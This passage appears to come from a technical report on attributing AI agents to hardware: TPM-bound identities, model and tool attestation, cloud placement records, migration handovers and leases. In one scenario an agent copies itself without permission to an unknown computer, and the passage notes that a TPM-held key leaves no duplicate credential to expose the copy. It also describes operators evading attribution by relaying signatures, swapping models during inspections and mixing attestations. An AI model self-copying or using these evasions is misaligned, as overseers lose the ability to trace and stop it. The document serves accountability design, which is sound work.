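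In his May 2026 draft, Drake stated that each identity would require its own physical device, and that virtual TPMs could anchor an identity. The October version limits the first claim to the top two tiers, because a cloud provider can create as many virtual TPMs as it likes. On a rented virtual machine, the purchasing agent would reach only the virtual tier, so the claim would not cover it.

Even at the highest level, the rule makes fake identities more expensive but doesn't prevent them, because a well-funded operator can buy a box of security tokens. The portable tier provides an accurate count of tokens but does little for tracing, because the operator can unplug a token and carry it to another computer. A dishonest registrar could also invent fingerprints and label software keys as hardware. Drake acknowledges that the central index can't detect this and relies on accreditation and audits.

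The scheme also restricts honest operators. One server's TPM supports one sovereign identity, so the manufacturer would need a separate security token to give its e-mail agent an equally strong one. The TPM stays reserved after the agent is gone, so someone who buys the server second-hand can't use it for a new identity at that tier. Identities are also permanent. Drake gives no registrar or governing body the power to revoke one, and the registry has no way to shut down a harmful agent. Services may refuse to deal with the agent, but a ban lasts only as long as the service keeps a record of it.

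The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. It is an individual submission dated 27 October 2026 that expires in April 2027, and no working group has adopted it. Drake's company runs a trial registrar, and the two services he lists as accepting its credentials are also his. The registrar still uses an older method to register TPMs. Drake has tried the two-command procedure only as a proof of concept, on four TPMs.

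### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on an order shows that someone recently used the key in the registered TPM and that nobody has altered the order since, but it does not show that the harness or the model ran on that server.

Suppose a dishonest operator registers a server in Frankfurt but runs the harness on a computer in another country. A small program on the Frankfurt server receives orders over the network, has the TPM sign them and forwards them to the supplier. The supplier finds a genuine credential, the right key and a fresh signature, but an investigator who follows the record reaches a server with no agent on it. Disconnecting the server would prevent the agent from signing under this identity, and the server's network logs might lead to the other computer. But the harness would keep running, and the agent could still use services that don't require a signature.

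*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a related attack, in which a malicious program forwards an attestation request to an approved machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. A verifier can defeat this attack by checking that the evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. That check doesn't help in the Frankfurt case, where the registered machine makes the connection itself and every key is where it should be. Drake accepts a similar limit in his registry, which leaves software checks to other systems. Malware on the registered host may be able to use the signing key and act as the agent.

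The host can refuse to sign for programs on other machines. An individual draft submitted to the IETF in February 2026 lets the software that issues credentials on a host confirm that the program asking for one is on the same host, typically through a local channel that the operating system controls. The forwarding program would pass this check because it is also on that host. A stricter method is to seal the key, so that the TPM allows its use only while the server's measurements match an approved state. *Proof of Cloud* describes sealing as a standard use of measured start-up. If the server measured the forwarding program as it loaded, the TPM would no longer allow use of the sealed key. Drake's template for the signing key sets no such condition.

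Sealing leaves a gap because an approved harness carries out instructions from another machine, the inference host. The operator could point the harness at the operator's own computer, where a second agent writes the replies that should come from the model. The harness would then place and sign whatever orders the second agent chose. If the operator changed only an address in an unmeasured configuration file, the server's measurements would stay the same.

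### Attesting the model and tools

The proposed remedy is to make the credential depend on the agent's model and tools as well as its machine. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, makes this the first of three requirements for governing agents. The other two are that outsiders can verify what the agent ran and that its interactions leave records nobody can alter unnoticed. An agent's certificate names the model's provider, name and version, and contains a hash of its tools:

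*H* = SHA-256(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool)

Before granting access, a verifier recomputes *H* from the agent's current tools and refuses if the result differs from the one in the certificate. Suppose the purchasing agent has a certificate for a browser and an e-mail tool and then adds a payment tool from a plug-in marketplace. Its certificate stops working until a responsible person or company approves the change. New messages and memories don't affect the hash, so ordinary work can continue. Zhou argues that the proof in *Binding Agent ID* would not detect the new tool, because it covers the agent's program, which stays the same when the agent acquires a tool while running. For closed-source tools, Zhou's method hashes only the public description, so a supplier can change the underlying code without changing *H*.

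Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, used a simulation to measure what an organisation gains by comparing a calling agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions when it receives a request. Identity checks alone can't catch a swapped model, because the agent's key and certificate stay the same.

| Attack | Stopped without defences | Stopped with the model, tool and instruction checks |
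|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a malicious version | 81% | 100% |
| Altering the standing instructions | 27% | 100% |

With every defence switched on, including checks on certificates and permissions, the share of all attacks contained rose from 43% to 84%. These results show that comparing an agent with its approved version is useful when the reported values are accurate, but not that a receiving organisation can get accurate values from a stranger. The simulation ran in a single process, and nothing measured the host. On a real network, a dishonest caller could run one model and report the hash of another.

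Hardware can supply the missing evidence if it measures the model before the model runs. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small test of the idea. The experimenters entered a model's hash in a TPM register and had the TPM sign the register together with a nonce and a hash of the agent's output. When they entered a different model hash, the verifier found the mismatch. Replacing the output also invalidated the evidence. However, the TPM was simulated in software and the model's hash was a placeholder, so the test shows only that the components work together.

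*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) links an answer to the program that produced it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates it from the rest of the machine. The hardware signs a measurement of the program together with

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the input and *r* the response. A verifier with the program's source code can compute the expected measurement and confirm that this program, given *x*, returned *r* inside protected hardware. A model vendor could attach such a statement to each reply. The harness could then reject replies that lacked one, which would expose the operator who had substituted a computer of its own. But if the measured program merely passes the question to a model elsewhere, the statement proves only that it passed on the question and returned an answer.

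An operator may also load the approved model only for inspections and use another for the real work. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes this attack for models on users' own devices. Its defence is to watermark the model's parameters and check the watermark from a protected part of the processor while the model is in use. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, every layer failed the check after the researchers replaced all the parameters.

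Where no suitable hardware is available, Zhou proposes replaying some of the agent's calls. The verifier runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs. If a substitute model gives a detectably different answer to a share *ε* of requests, it passes *n* randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. After *n* passes, the verifier can therefore conclude that

*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

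where *α* is the risk of error that the verifier accepts. A hundred passes with *α* at 5% still allow a substitute that differs on about 3% of requests, which could include the one harmful order. The method also requires a model that gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that they varied in this respect by a factor of 5.8.

Checking an agent's model and tools leaves much of its surroundings unchecked. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, places external tools and services outside the attested boundary, even when every agent runs inside it. For the purchasing agent, these include the browser company's sandbox and the suppliers' websites. Text from a website goes into the model's input, so instructions hidden on a page can redirect an agent whose model, tools and standing instructions are all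 approved. Nguyen and Husain treat this as a separate problem that their checks don't address. The survey also notes that evidence is useful only to a recipient who can interpret it. The supplier can learn nothing from a hash of a closed model unless the vendor publishes the value to compare it with.

*Who Governs the Machine?* suggests fixing the set of tools when a session starts and including them in the first measurement. One attestation would then cover the machine, the model and the tools, and no unapproved tool could be added during the session. Approved tools can still be harmful in combination. For example, an agent could leak customer files by using one tool to read them and another to e-mail them. Attesting the code of a conventional service comes close to attesting its behaviour, because the code is fixed and its execution is predictable. But an agent decides what to do as it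 runs, so measurements taken at the start don't show what it will do.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting the actions themselves. AEGIS, its system for agents on high-performance computing clusters, checks whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job it is allowed to do. It also looks for suspicious patterns across agents that share the cluster. For the purchasing agent, the constraints might be a list of approved suppliers and a maximum quantity. Somebody has to choose them in advance, and an order for forty filters of the wrong size from an approved supplier would satisfy both.

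## Finding the physical machine behind a cloud service

When the purchasing agent ran on the manufacturer's own server, an investigator could look up server 14 in the manufacturer's inventory and go to it. If the harness moves back to a rented virtual machine, the inventory no longer helps. The manufacturer knows the virtual machine's name, but the cloud provider chooses the physical server and normally doesn't tell the customer which one it is.

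### From the agent's process to the building

Suppose the agent placed a harmful order at 14:03 and an investigator wants to find the hardware behind it. The harness is a process, a running program that the operating system identifies by number. The process may run in a container, which packages a program with its files and isolates them from other programs on the same operating system. The container runs on a virtual machine, which runs on a physical server in a data centre. Different companies may keep the records that connect these layers.

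| Link | Who knows it | How long the record usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Process to container | The operator, or a company that runs the agent for the operator | Until the process ends, unless the harness writes a log |
| Container to virtual machine | Whoever runs the scheduler, the software that decides where each container starts | Often only hours, unless someone copies the logs elsewhere |
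| Virtual machine to physical server | The cloud provider | As long as the provider chooses, unless a law or contract sets a period |
| Physical server to data centre | The cloud provider, from its inventory | Usually as long as the server is in service |

Records close to the agent tend to disappear first. Operating systems reuse process numbers, and Kubernetes, a widely used container scheduler, deletes its event records after an hour by default. An investigator a week later depends on whatever logs the operator kept, and a dishonest operator may have kept none or altered them. The operator can't alter the record that links the virtual machine to the server, because the cloud provider keeps it. This placement record shows which server ran which customer's workload and when.

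Some customers can see part of this information. Google Cloud's *View the physical location of a Compute Engine instance* describes four levels: the host (one physical server), the sub-block (hosts in one enclosure), the block and the cluster. Google provides this so that customers can place cooperating machines close together to reduce network delays, or on separate servers so that one fault doesn't stop them all. Google Cloud's *View topology of a compute instance* lists several types of AI machine whose relative positions customers can see. For most other virtual machines, Google hides even the host's ID until the customer asks for it.

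The host ID is little use to outsiders. Google gives each customer organisation its own ID for a host, so two companies sharing a server shouldn't be able to find that out by comparing IDs. Customers can see the ID only while the virtual machine is running. Google Cloud also lists a known issue in which a machine's metadata may show an old host. If the manufacturer had saved the correct ID at 14:03, it could give the ID to Google, but the supplier couldn't use it to find the server.

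Providers have a security reason to hide which server a customer uses. An attacker who knows this can try to rent space on the same server and spy on the customer through the shared hardware. Google lets an organisation stop its projects from exposing host IDs, and gives security-sensitive workloads as an example of when to do so.

### Virtual security chips

A virtual machine can have its own TPM, but the cloud provider emulates the chip in software. Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview* explains that each Shielded VM has a dedicated virtual TPM. Google's own certificate authority, rather than a chip maker, issues the virtual TPM's certificate, according to Zimmerman (2018), a Google engineer. A customer with the right permission can fetch the virtual TPM's public keys from Google, which describes them as a way to verify the virtual machine's identity.

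AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a similar device called NitroTPM. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes it as a virtual device provided by AWS's own system. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, signs the attestation. AWS holds two of the registers for early start-up code at constant values so that it can update that code safely, so nobody can use them to tell one server from another.

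AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists all the document's fields, which include the time, the measurements, an optional nonce and an ID for the hypervisor module that issued the document, but no processor ID. The certificates lead back to AWS. A supplier who checks the document therefore relies on AWS's assurance that a virtual machine started with certain software, and would have to ask AWS which server it was on. AWS (2025) extended this kind of attestation to virtual machines with AI chips, so an agent that runs its own model on rented chips could also provide such a document.

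A virtual TPM can still narrow the search. Google logs when a virtual machine starts and shuts down, along with a count of its restarts. These entries can show that the purchasing agent's virtual machine was running at 14:03, and a signature from its virtual TPM can link the order to that machine. Google can then look for the physical server in its placement records.

The signature is only as reliable as the provider's software. *Proof of Cloud* notes that a compromised host can undermine a virtual TPM's isolation. Newer designs place the virtual TPM inside the protected part of a confidential virtual machine, where the host can't easily interfere with it. This protects the key better, but it doesn't tie the virtual machine to a particular host.

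### Confidential virtual machines that identify the processor

The processor running a confidential virtual machine signs an attestation, so a verifier may be able to identify the chip without relying on the cloud provider. Whether that works depends on which key the processor uses. An IETF (2024) draft describes two keys for AMD's SEV-SNP, one derived from a secret unique to the chip and the other from a secret that AMD shares with a cloud provider.

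AWS uses both kinds of key. On its Dedicated Hosts, physical servers that a customer rents whole, the processor signs with the per-chip key. On servers that several customers share, it signs with a key that AMD issues for AWS. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, the verifier of a Dedicated Host uses the chip's ID to fetch that chip's certificate from AMD, while on a shared server the certificate chain shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware under a key for AWS.

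In *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*, the confidential-computing company enclaive reports that Microsoft's Azure and Google showed the AMD chip's ID, while AWS replaced it with zeroes. The comparison doesn't mention Dedicated Hosts, so its finding about AWS applies to shared servers. According to *Proof of Cloud*, Intel's TDX attestations contain a platform ID that is unique to the processor and available to every confidential virtual machine on it.

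| Confidential virtual machine | What the attestation identifies |
|---|---|
| AMD on a shared AWS server | A genuine AMD processor using AWS's key |
| AMD on an AWS Dedicated Host | One particular processor |
| AMD on Azure or Google | One particular processor |
| Intel TDX | One particular processor |

A chip ID lets a verifier recognise the same processor at different times. AMD's reports also contain an ID that stays with one virtual machine for its lifetime, so a verifier can distinguish two virtual machines that started from the same image. Neither ID shows where the chip is, so someone still has to know which server contains it.

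The chip may even be in the operator's home, where physical attacks are easier. *Proof of Cloud* cites attacks that read the traffic between processor and memory with equipment costing under $1,000, and others in which researchers with physical access extracted attestation keys. It therefore proposes combining the processor's attestation with one from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. A verifier could then check that the agent is running in that provider's data centre.

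On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the method compares two records of the same start-up. The virtual TPM keeps one, and the processor keeps the other in registers that the cloud provider can't alter. If the records disagree, the TPM's statement may be false or may come from another machine. To keep the details private, the comparison can run inside the confidential virtual machine, so that the verifier receives only a yes or no.

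A customer who rents a bare server and installs its own hypervisor must provide stronger evidence, because it could have tampered with that software. Without it, a dishonest customer could run the agent at home, forward the TPM requests to an untampered cloud server, and present genuine statements from the two machines as if they came from one. *Proof of Cloud* calls this a "mix-and-match" attack and describes a three-step defence.

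1. The server's physical TPM measures the host software, including the program that acts as the virtual TPM.
2. The TPM seals the virtual TPM's signing key to those measurements.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in the attestation that the processor signs.

These steps link the agent's virtual machine to one server without relying on the operator. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the provider controls both the virtual TPM and its certificate, and the authors concede that the proof depends on the provider's integrity. They argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by cheating. That is plausible if the suspect is one of thousands of customers, but less so if the provider runs the harmful agent itself.

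The prototype uses Intel TDX on Google's cloud. The authors say AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers the method needs for measurements after launch. Arm's design has them, but the authors knew of no widely available hardware for it in October 2025.

### Shared inference

The harness can stay on one virtual machine for weeks, but its calls to the model may go to many inference hosts, each of which serves many agents.

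Suppose the model vendor has 50 identical server groups, each holding one copy of the model, and sends each call to a group at random. The chance that a particular group does not receive a given call is 49 in 50, or 0.98. The chance that it receives none of the purchasing agent's 200 calls is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. The expected number of groups that handle at least one call is therefore

50 × (1 − 0.98^200) ≈ 49

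Even a short task of ten calls would reach about nine groups, and fifty calls would reach about 32. A record of these machines would include nearly the whole service, and a record for any other busy customer would look much the same.

Vendors have a reason to route calls less randomly. Each call from the harness repeats the shopping list and the history of earlier steps, and a group that has kept its earlier computation for that text can avoid repeating the work. If every call went to the same group, the 200 calls would touch one group instead of 49. Some calls will probably go elsewhere when that group is busy or fails. If 95% go to the usual group and the rest go at random to any of the 50, each of the other groups has a chance of 0.05 ÷ 50, or 0.001, of receiving a given call. The expected total is then

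1 + 49 × (1 − 0.999^200) ≈ 10

Repeat routing shortens the list, but even if all 200 calls went to one group, that group could be answering dozens of other customers in the same second. An investigator who found the right server would still need the vendor's records to learn whose call it processed at 14:03.

The vendor can answer that question from its account and session log. *Who Owns This Agent?* assumes that the vendor keeps the input, output, time, session identifier and account of every call for a limited period. The vendor could use this log to find all 200 calls and close the account without knowing which servers handled them. The log is therefore often more useful than a hardware record for the model, although a record of the server can be useful for a harness that stays on one virtual machine. An operator that runs its own model on rented AI chips has no separate vendor, so its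 inference host may also need a placement record.

A session log is hard to search from outside. A supplier that receives an order can't see which vendor or session is behind it, and the vendor can't see what the harness did with the session's replies. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as an example. Hugging Face began reconstructing the attack from its own systems while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected.

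### Short-lived functions and chains of providers

Some agent harnesses don't stay on one machine for long. In a function service, the operator uploads code and the cloud provider runs it when an event arrives, often for only a few seconds and on any server with spare capacity. A purchasing agent could keep its memory in a database and start a new function for each step. If the provider assigned 200 steps at random to 50 servers, the agent would run on about 49 of them.

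The time of an order may not be enough to find the right run. If each function runs for three seconds and the supplier's clock is off by five seconds, the investigator may look up a different run on a different server. The provider can avoid this by giving each run an identifier, which the harness would have to include with its order. But even a perfect record would lead to a server that the agent left within seconds. As with the model, the account is more useful than the server, because the provider can use it to block new runs.

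Resellers add another set of records. A cloud reseller rents capacity from a larger provider and rents it out under its own name. The larger provider's placement record shows the reseller as the customer, and the reseller may be the only one who knows that the virtual machine belonged to the manufacturer. Customer identification duties partly determine how carefully the reseller has checked the manufacturer's identity.

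The same can happen with models. *Who Owns This Agent?* names OpenRouter and Fireworks AI among the companies that provide access to open-source models, and treats their customers' accounts as vendor accounts. If such a company passes a call on to another company's servers, the second company may see only the first company's account. An investigator would then need both companies' logs to reach the operator, and a way to match the call between them, such as a shared request number or a precise time.

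A single order can involve several such companies. The supplier's log contains a network address that belongs to the browser company. The browser company may rent its sandboxes from a container service, which rents virtual machines from a reseller, which rents them from a cloud provider. To find the physical browser host, the investigator has to ask each company who provided the resource in use at 14:03. To find the purchasing agent's harness, the investigator needs the browser company's record of which customer opened the session and from where.

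The search fails if any of the four companies has deleted its record. If each company has a 90% chance of still having its record, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one company deletes its logs after a week, the search can fail even though the others keep theirs for a year. A long chain therefore needs a common minimum storage period and identifiers that each company passes to the next.

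### Making placement records available

A cloud provider could keep its placement records private and answer lawful requests for them. Each record would need the customer's account, the virtual machine, the physical server, and the start and end times. If one record takes 200 bytes, a million placements a day would fill only 73 gigabytes a year. A billion short functions a day would fill 73 terabytes a year, which is more burdensome but still possible for a large provider. Checking and answering requests could cost more than storing the records.

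Outsiders learn nothing from this arrangement unless they make a valid request. But the provider accumulates a long record of its customers' activity, which thieves could steal and governments could make overly broad demands for. Outsiders also have to rely on the provider's own account, given after the harm has happened. Publishing a daily hash of the log would let an auditor detect later changes without revealing the log's contents, but it wouldn't show that the original entries were true.

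Alternatively, the provider could sign a placement statement whenever a virtual machine starts. The statement would name the virtual machine, the server and the time, and could include a hash of the agent's public key. The supplier could check the signature before accepting an order instead of waiting for an investigation. A placement statement would combine the host ID that Google already shows some customers with a signed attestation like the one AWS already provides, which has no processor ID.

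The provider could give each customer a different ID for the same server and keep the key that connects the IDs, so that suppliers could not link orders from unrelated companies on that server. If the statement also included the processor's attestation, the provider could not claim that the virtual machine ran on a different chip without contradicting that evidence. *Proof of Cloud* reports little loss of performance in its prototype, but providers would have to build the system and suppliers would have to check the statements.

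Customers could instead rent whole servers. An AWS customer can assign a virtual machine to a Dedicated Host by giving the host's ID, as AWS shows in its instructions for moving machines between hosts. With SEV-SNP switched on, the per-chip key lets a verifier confirm that successive attestations come from the same processor. Because no other customer has a workload on the server, an investigator who reaches it has fewer agents to distinguish, and the provider can stop the server without harming other customers.

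The cost depends mainly on how much of the server the agent uses. According to AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*, SEV-SNP on a shared server adds 10% of the standard hourly price, or about $15 a month for a virtual machine that costs 20 cents an hour. A Dedicated Host has no surcharge, but the customer pays for the whole server. A harness that needs a fiftieth of a server would leave the rest idle unless the manufacturer had other work to run on it.

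| Option | Cost | Privacy | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps records and answers lawful requests | Low for ordinary virtual machines | Outsiders see nothing without a request; the provider holds a detailed history | The provider's word, given after the event |
| Provider signs placement statements | New software for providers and checks by recipients | Good if each customer sees a different server ID | The provider's word at the time, with stronger evidence if the processor also signs |
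| Customer rents a whole server | High for a small harness | No other customers on the server, but a constant chip ID can link the agent's actions | A per-chip key identifies the processor; the provider must still say where it is |

Private placement records are probably enough for an agent that buys filters, if the supplier complains before the provider deletes the records. Renting a whole server is easier to justify for an agent that can move large sums or change industrial controls, where a dispute about which machine acted could be expensive. Signed statements suit services that need to check an agent before accepting its request but can't expect every customer to rent a server. All three options also require the operator to record which agent ran in which virtual machine, because one virtual machine can run several agents.

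## Keeping the record correct when an agent moves

A placement statement that a cloud provider signs when a virtual machine starts can be out of date within hours. Suppose the provider signs one at 09:00 for the purchasing agent's virtual machine. At noon an engineer has to repair the server, so the provider moves the virtual machine to another server without stopping it. When the harmful order goes out at 14:03, the statement's signature is still valid, but an investigator who relies on the statement will look at the server the agent left at noon.

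How to correct the record depends on who moved the agent and which of its parts went with it.

### Four kinds of movement

The parts that matter are the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), the harness, its memory and the agent's credential. If the agent calls a vendor's model, the weights stay in the vendor's data centre however often the harness moves. Only a self-hosted agent's weights have to move with it.

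| Movement | What moves | Who knows | What happens to the binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider shifts a running workload | The whole virtual machine, with harness, memory, virtual TPM and credential, and any weights stored on it | The provider; often not the operator | It follows the virtual machine, but the entry for the physical server becomes false |
| The operator redeploys the agent | Harness and saved memory, and weights if self-hosted; the credential only if its key is in a file | The operator | It breaks if the key is in the old machine's TPM, and becomes false if the operator copies the key |
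| The agent hands its task to another agent | Instructions and part of the memory | The operators of the two agents, if they keep logs | It stays true for both agents but doesn't show which of them is doing the task |
| The agent copies itself without permission | Harness and memory, and weights if self-hosted; perhaps the credential | Possibly nobody | It stays true for the original and doesn't cover the copy |

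Cloud providers move running virtual machines to repair servers or spread the load. In a live migration, the provider copies the virtual machine's memory to a new server while the machine keeps running on the old one, pauses it briefly to copy the last changes, and resumes it on the new server. The provider also has to move the contents of the virtual TPM, or the agent's key would stop working. The supplier therefore receives valid signatures from the same key before and after the migration, and the provider's placement record may be the only record of the move.

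An operator may redeploy an agent to upgrade a server, switch to a cheaper provider or recover from a crash. The agent's key can't leave the old server's TPM, so the agent can't sign anything until it has a new binding. This is inconvenient but safer than a binding that becomes false, because the supplier notices a missing signature and can refuse the order. If the key were stored in a file and the operator copied it to the new server, the orders would look normal while the record named the wrong machine.

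### Attesting again on arrival

The new machine can attest before the agent resumes work. The verifier sends a nonce, checks the answer and updates the record. After a redeployment this works as it did the first time, because the new server has started up and measured its own software.

After a live migration, the same check can give a misleading result. The virtual machine hasn't restarted, so its virtual TPM still holds the measurements from its start on the old server. The virtual TPM signs the new nonce with the old key, and the verifier receives a fresh, valid attestation with no information about the new server. To correct the record, the verifier needs evidence from a layer below the virtual machine, such as a new placement statement from the provider or, on processors that include a chip ID in their attestations, an attestation with the new chip's ID. A provider that offers placement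 statements would have to sign one at every start and every move.

Somebody also has to trigger the check. The operator can trigger it after a redeployment, but only the provider knows when it has moved a virtual machine, so the provider has to notify the verifier of the move. Having the harness look up its own host periodically is less reliable, because the metadata it reads can be out of date.

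### Signed handovers

Attesting on arrival identifies the new machine, but doesn't show that the agent on it came from the old one. A thief with a copy of the harness could attest from their own computer and ask the registrar to update the record. A signed handover prevents this by requiring a signature from the old machine's key to approve the new machine.

Drake describes such a procedure in his October 2026 draft. Suppose the purchasing agent runs on the manufacturer's own server 14, and the manufacturer wants to replace that server with server 15.

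1. The registry issues a random challenge for this one change. The text to be signed also names the agent, both servers' bindings and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse the signature for another purpose.
2. The agent's key in server 14's TPM signs it.
3. Server 15 goes through the same enrolment as server 14 did.
4. The registry adds server 15 and permanently disables server 14 in a single operation.

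If the registry disabled server 14 first and then failed to enrol server 15, the agent would have no working key. If it added server 15 and disabled server 14 a day later, both servers could act under one identifier for that day. Making both changes in one step avoids these problems. The registry also keeps the old binding in its history, so an investigator can still connect last month's order to server 14.

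Disabling a binding does not stop the harness on the old server, so the manufacturer has to shut that harness down separately. A token that the registrar issued just before the change also remains valid until it expires. For a large order, a supplier can therefore ask the registrar whether the binding is still active or require a new signature from the hardware.

When an agent moves to a stronger class of hardware, such as from a software key to a TPM, Drake requires the old and new keys to sign the same challenge. This proves that somebody controlled both keys at the time of the change, which is all he claims. In an earlier version, from April 2026, he proposed that a server's TPM and a security token both sign a random number within 365 milliseconds to prove that they were physically close. That was weak evidence, because a signal in optical fibre can reach the far side of the Earth and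 return in about 200 milliseconds. The October draft says that joint signatures don't prove proximity.

The registrar has to reject any move to weaker hardware. This would happen if the manufacturer moved the agent from server 14, which has a physical TPM, to a rented virtual machine with a virtual one. Drake's reason is that a weaker key would make a strongly protected identity easier to take over. But moving to a rented machine is an ordinary business decision, and the manufacturer would have to register the agent again under a new identifier. An investigator could then mistake one agent for two, and an operator could use the move to escape a bad record. The April draft had a remedy for a similar case, in which an agent moved between separately run registries. The old and new records pointed to each other, and Drake advised reputation services to carry over the agent's reputation but give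 it less weight.

A handover also requires the old machine to still work. If server 14 burns out, its key is lost and can't be used to approve a successor. Drake's solution is to enrol a backup in advance, such as a security token kept in a safe, which can sign in the server's place. Without a backup, the manufacturer permanently loses control of the identity, even if it has the receipt for the server. Requiring a key is deliberate, since otherwise a thief could claim to have lost a device and enrol another. It is also a mistake to sell server 14 with its binding still active, because whoever has the server can then sign as the agent.

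Much of this procedure is still a plan. The interface of Drake's reference registry can create records and check for duplicates, but the commands for changing a binding don't work yet.

### When the task moves and the agent stays

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange the delivery, and the freight agent books a lorry to the wrong country. No software has moved, and both agents' records are correct. But the manufacturer's record leads to an agent that didn't make the booking.

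A handover record could fill this gap. It would list the task, both agents, the time and the limits on what the receiving agent may do, such as a maximum price. Both agents would sign it with their own keys and each operator would keep a copy, so the freight company couldn't later deny accepting the job and the manufacturer couldn't claim it had set a lower maximum price. The freight agent would then sign the booking with its own key and include the record's number. If the purchasing agent instead signed whatever the freight agent sent it, the booking would appear to come from the manufacturer's server.

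Whether anyone can require handover records depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. A company that runs every agent involved can require the records. Several companies on a shared platform can agree to keep them, although no single company can force the others to. The open internet has no central authority, so the purchasing agent may have to accept a freight agent that signs nothing or go without one.

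### Locked credentials and approved machines

A signed handover can also help a thief. Malware that can make server 14's TPM sign orders could also make it sign a handover to the thief's computer. The registry would then disable the manufacturer's server and list the thief's computer as the agent's new hardware.

Drake offers two ways to guard against this. The stricter one is a hardware lock, which permanently ties the identity to one device. No later signature can add a machine or move the identity, and services can see from its tokens that the lock is on. His example is a surgical robot, for which a certifying body might insist on a lock. A lock is a poor choice for the purchasing agent because servers wear out, and the identity becomes unusable when the server's TPM fails.

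The milder option is a hold, which the operator can turn on and off. While it is on, the registry rejects any change of machine unless the registrar approves the change, perhaps after phoning the manufacturer. The registrar can't make a change on its own, because every change still needs a signature from the agent's key. To change the record, a thief would have to control the server and also deceive the registrar. Neither a hold nor a lock keeps malware from signing orders on server 14.

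A credential can also be valid on a group of machines. The issuer keeps a list of, say, forty approved servers and issues credentials only to an agent whose attestation comes from one of them. The provider can then move the agent within the group without asking anyone, but an agent running on any other server gets no new credential. The issuer has to log which server produced each attestation, or the record will show only that the agent ran on one of the forty.

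For rented virtual machines, this kind of list requires processors that report an ID, which rules out AMD machines on shared AWS servers. The list also needs upkeep, because a provider that replaces its servers every five years would change about eight of the forty entries a year. Each late update would lock out an honest agent. The operator shouldn't control the list alone, since a dishonest operator could add a home computer.

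### Leases

All these methods depend on somebody reporting the move. A lease limits the damage when nobody does. It is a credential that expires after a short time unless the machine attests again, so an unrenewed entry lapses by itself.

Let *L* be the length of the lease, and suppose the agent renews each lease at the moment the old one expires. If the agent moves at a random moment, the time left on the lease is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*. The record is therefore wrong for *L* at most and, on average, for

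(0 + *L*) ÷ 2 = *L*/2

A five-minute lease leaves the record wrong for two and a half minutes on average, and a one-hour lease for half an hour. Shorter leases mean more work for the verifier. If *N* agents renew at evenly spread times, the verifier handles *N*/*L* renewals a second. For a million agents on five-minute leases, that is

1,000,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 3,333

and on one-hour leases it is 1,000,000 ÷ 3,600, or about 278. Multiplying the average error by the number of renewals a second gives *N*/2 whatever the length of the lease, so halving the error always doubles the work.

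| Lease | Record wrong after a move, on average | At most | Renewals a second for a million agents | Leases that expire in a one-minute verifier failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 16,667 | All |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3,333 | 20% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 278 | 1.7% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 | 0.07% |

The workload is manageable. If checking one attestation took a millisecond of processor time, four cores could keep up with 3,333 a second. Verifier outages are a more serious problem. If the verifier is down for a time *D* shorter than the lease length *L*, a share *D*/*L* of the agents lose their credentials. If it is down for longer than *L*, all of them do, including those that haven't moved.

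If the verifier fails and services reject expired credentials, a million legitimate agents stop working. If services accept expired credentials, an attacker who has moved an agent can keep the old record in use by disabling the verifier. When the verifier comes back, all million agents try to renew at once. If leases last five minutes and the verifier can handle twice the normal renewal rate, it would need another two and a half minutes to serve them.

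Drake calls the service that issues tokens a critical dependency and requires registrars to run it in more than one region. Other services can store the registrar's public keys to check unexpired tokens during a failure. Renewing early also helps, because an agent that renews halfway through each lease of length *L* always has at least *L*/2 left, so its lease won't expire during a shorter failure.

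Early renewal doubles the verifier's work and changes how long the record stays wrong after an agent moves. If the agent moves openly, it attests from its new machine at the next renewal, which comes after *L*/4 on average for a lease of length *L*. If it moves and never renews, which is the case investigators care more about, the old record stays until the lease runs out, after 3*L*/4 on average. With five-minute leases, the record is wrong for an average of 75 seconds after an open move and nearly four minutes after a silent one.

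How much this matters depends on how often agents move. If the purchasing agent moves once a day, a five-minute lease leaves its record wrong for less than 0.2% of the time, and a one-hour lease for about 2%. If the harness runs as a series of three-second functions on different servers, even a one-minute lease lasts twenty times as long as the agent stays on each server, and only the provider's log of each run can track the moves.

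A lease corrects only the information checked at renewal. After a live migration, an agent that renews using only its virtual TPM can keep doing so for months while the record still lists the server it started on. For the lease to correct the entry, the renewal has to include the processor's ID or a new placement statement.

### Unauthorised copies

Handovers and renewals work only if the machine involved takes part, and a copy that an agent makes without permission has no reason to. Suppose the purchasing agent copies its harness and memory to a computer that the manufacturer doesn't know about. If the agent's key is in a file, the copy may take the key too. Two machines will then be using one credential, and renewals from both can expose the duplicate. If the key is in a TPM, the copy can't take it, so there is no duplicate credential to detect.

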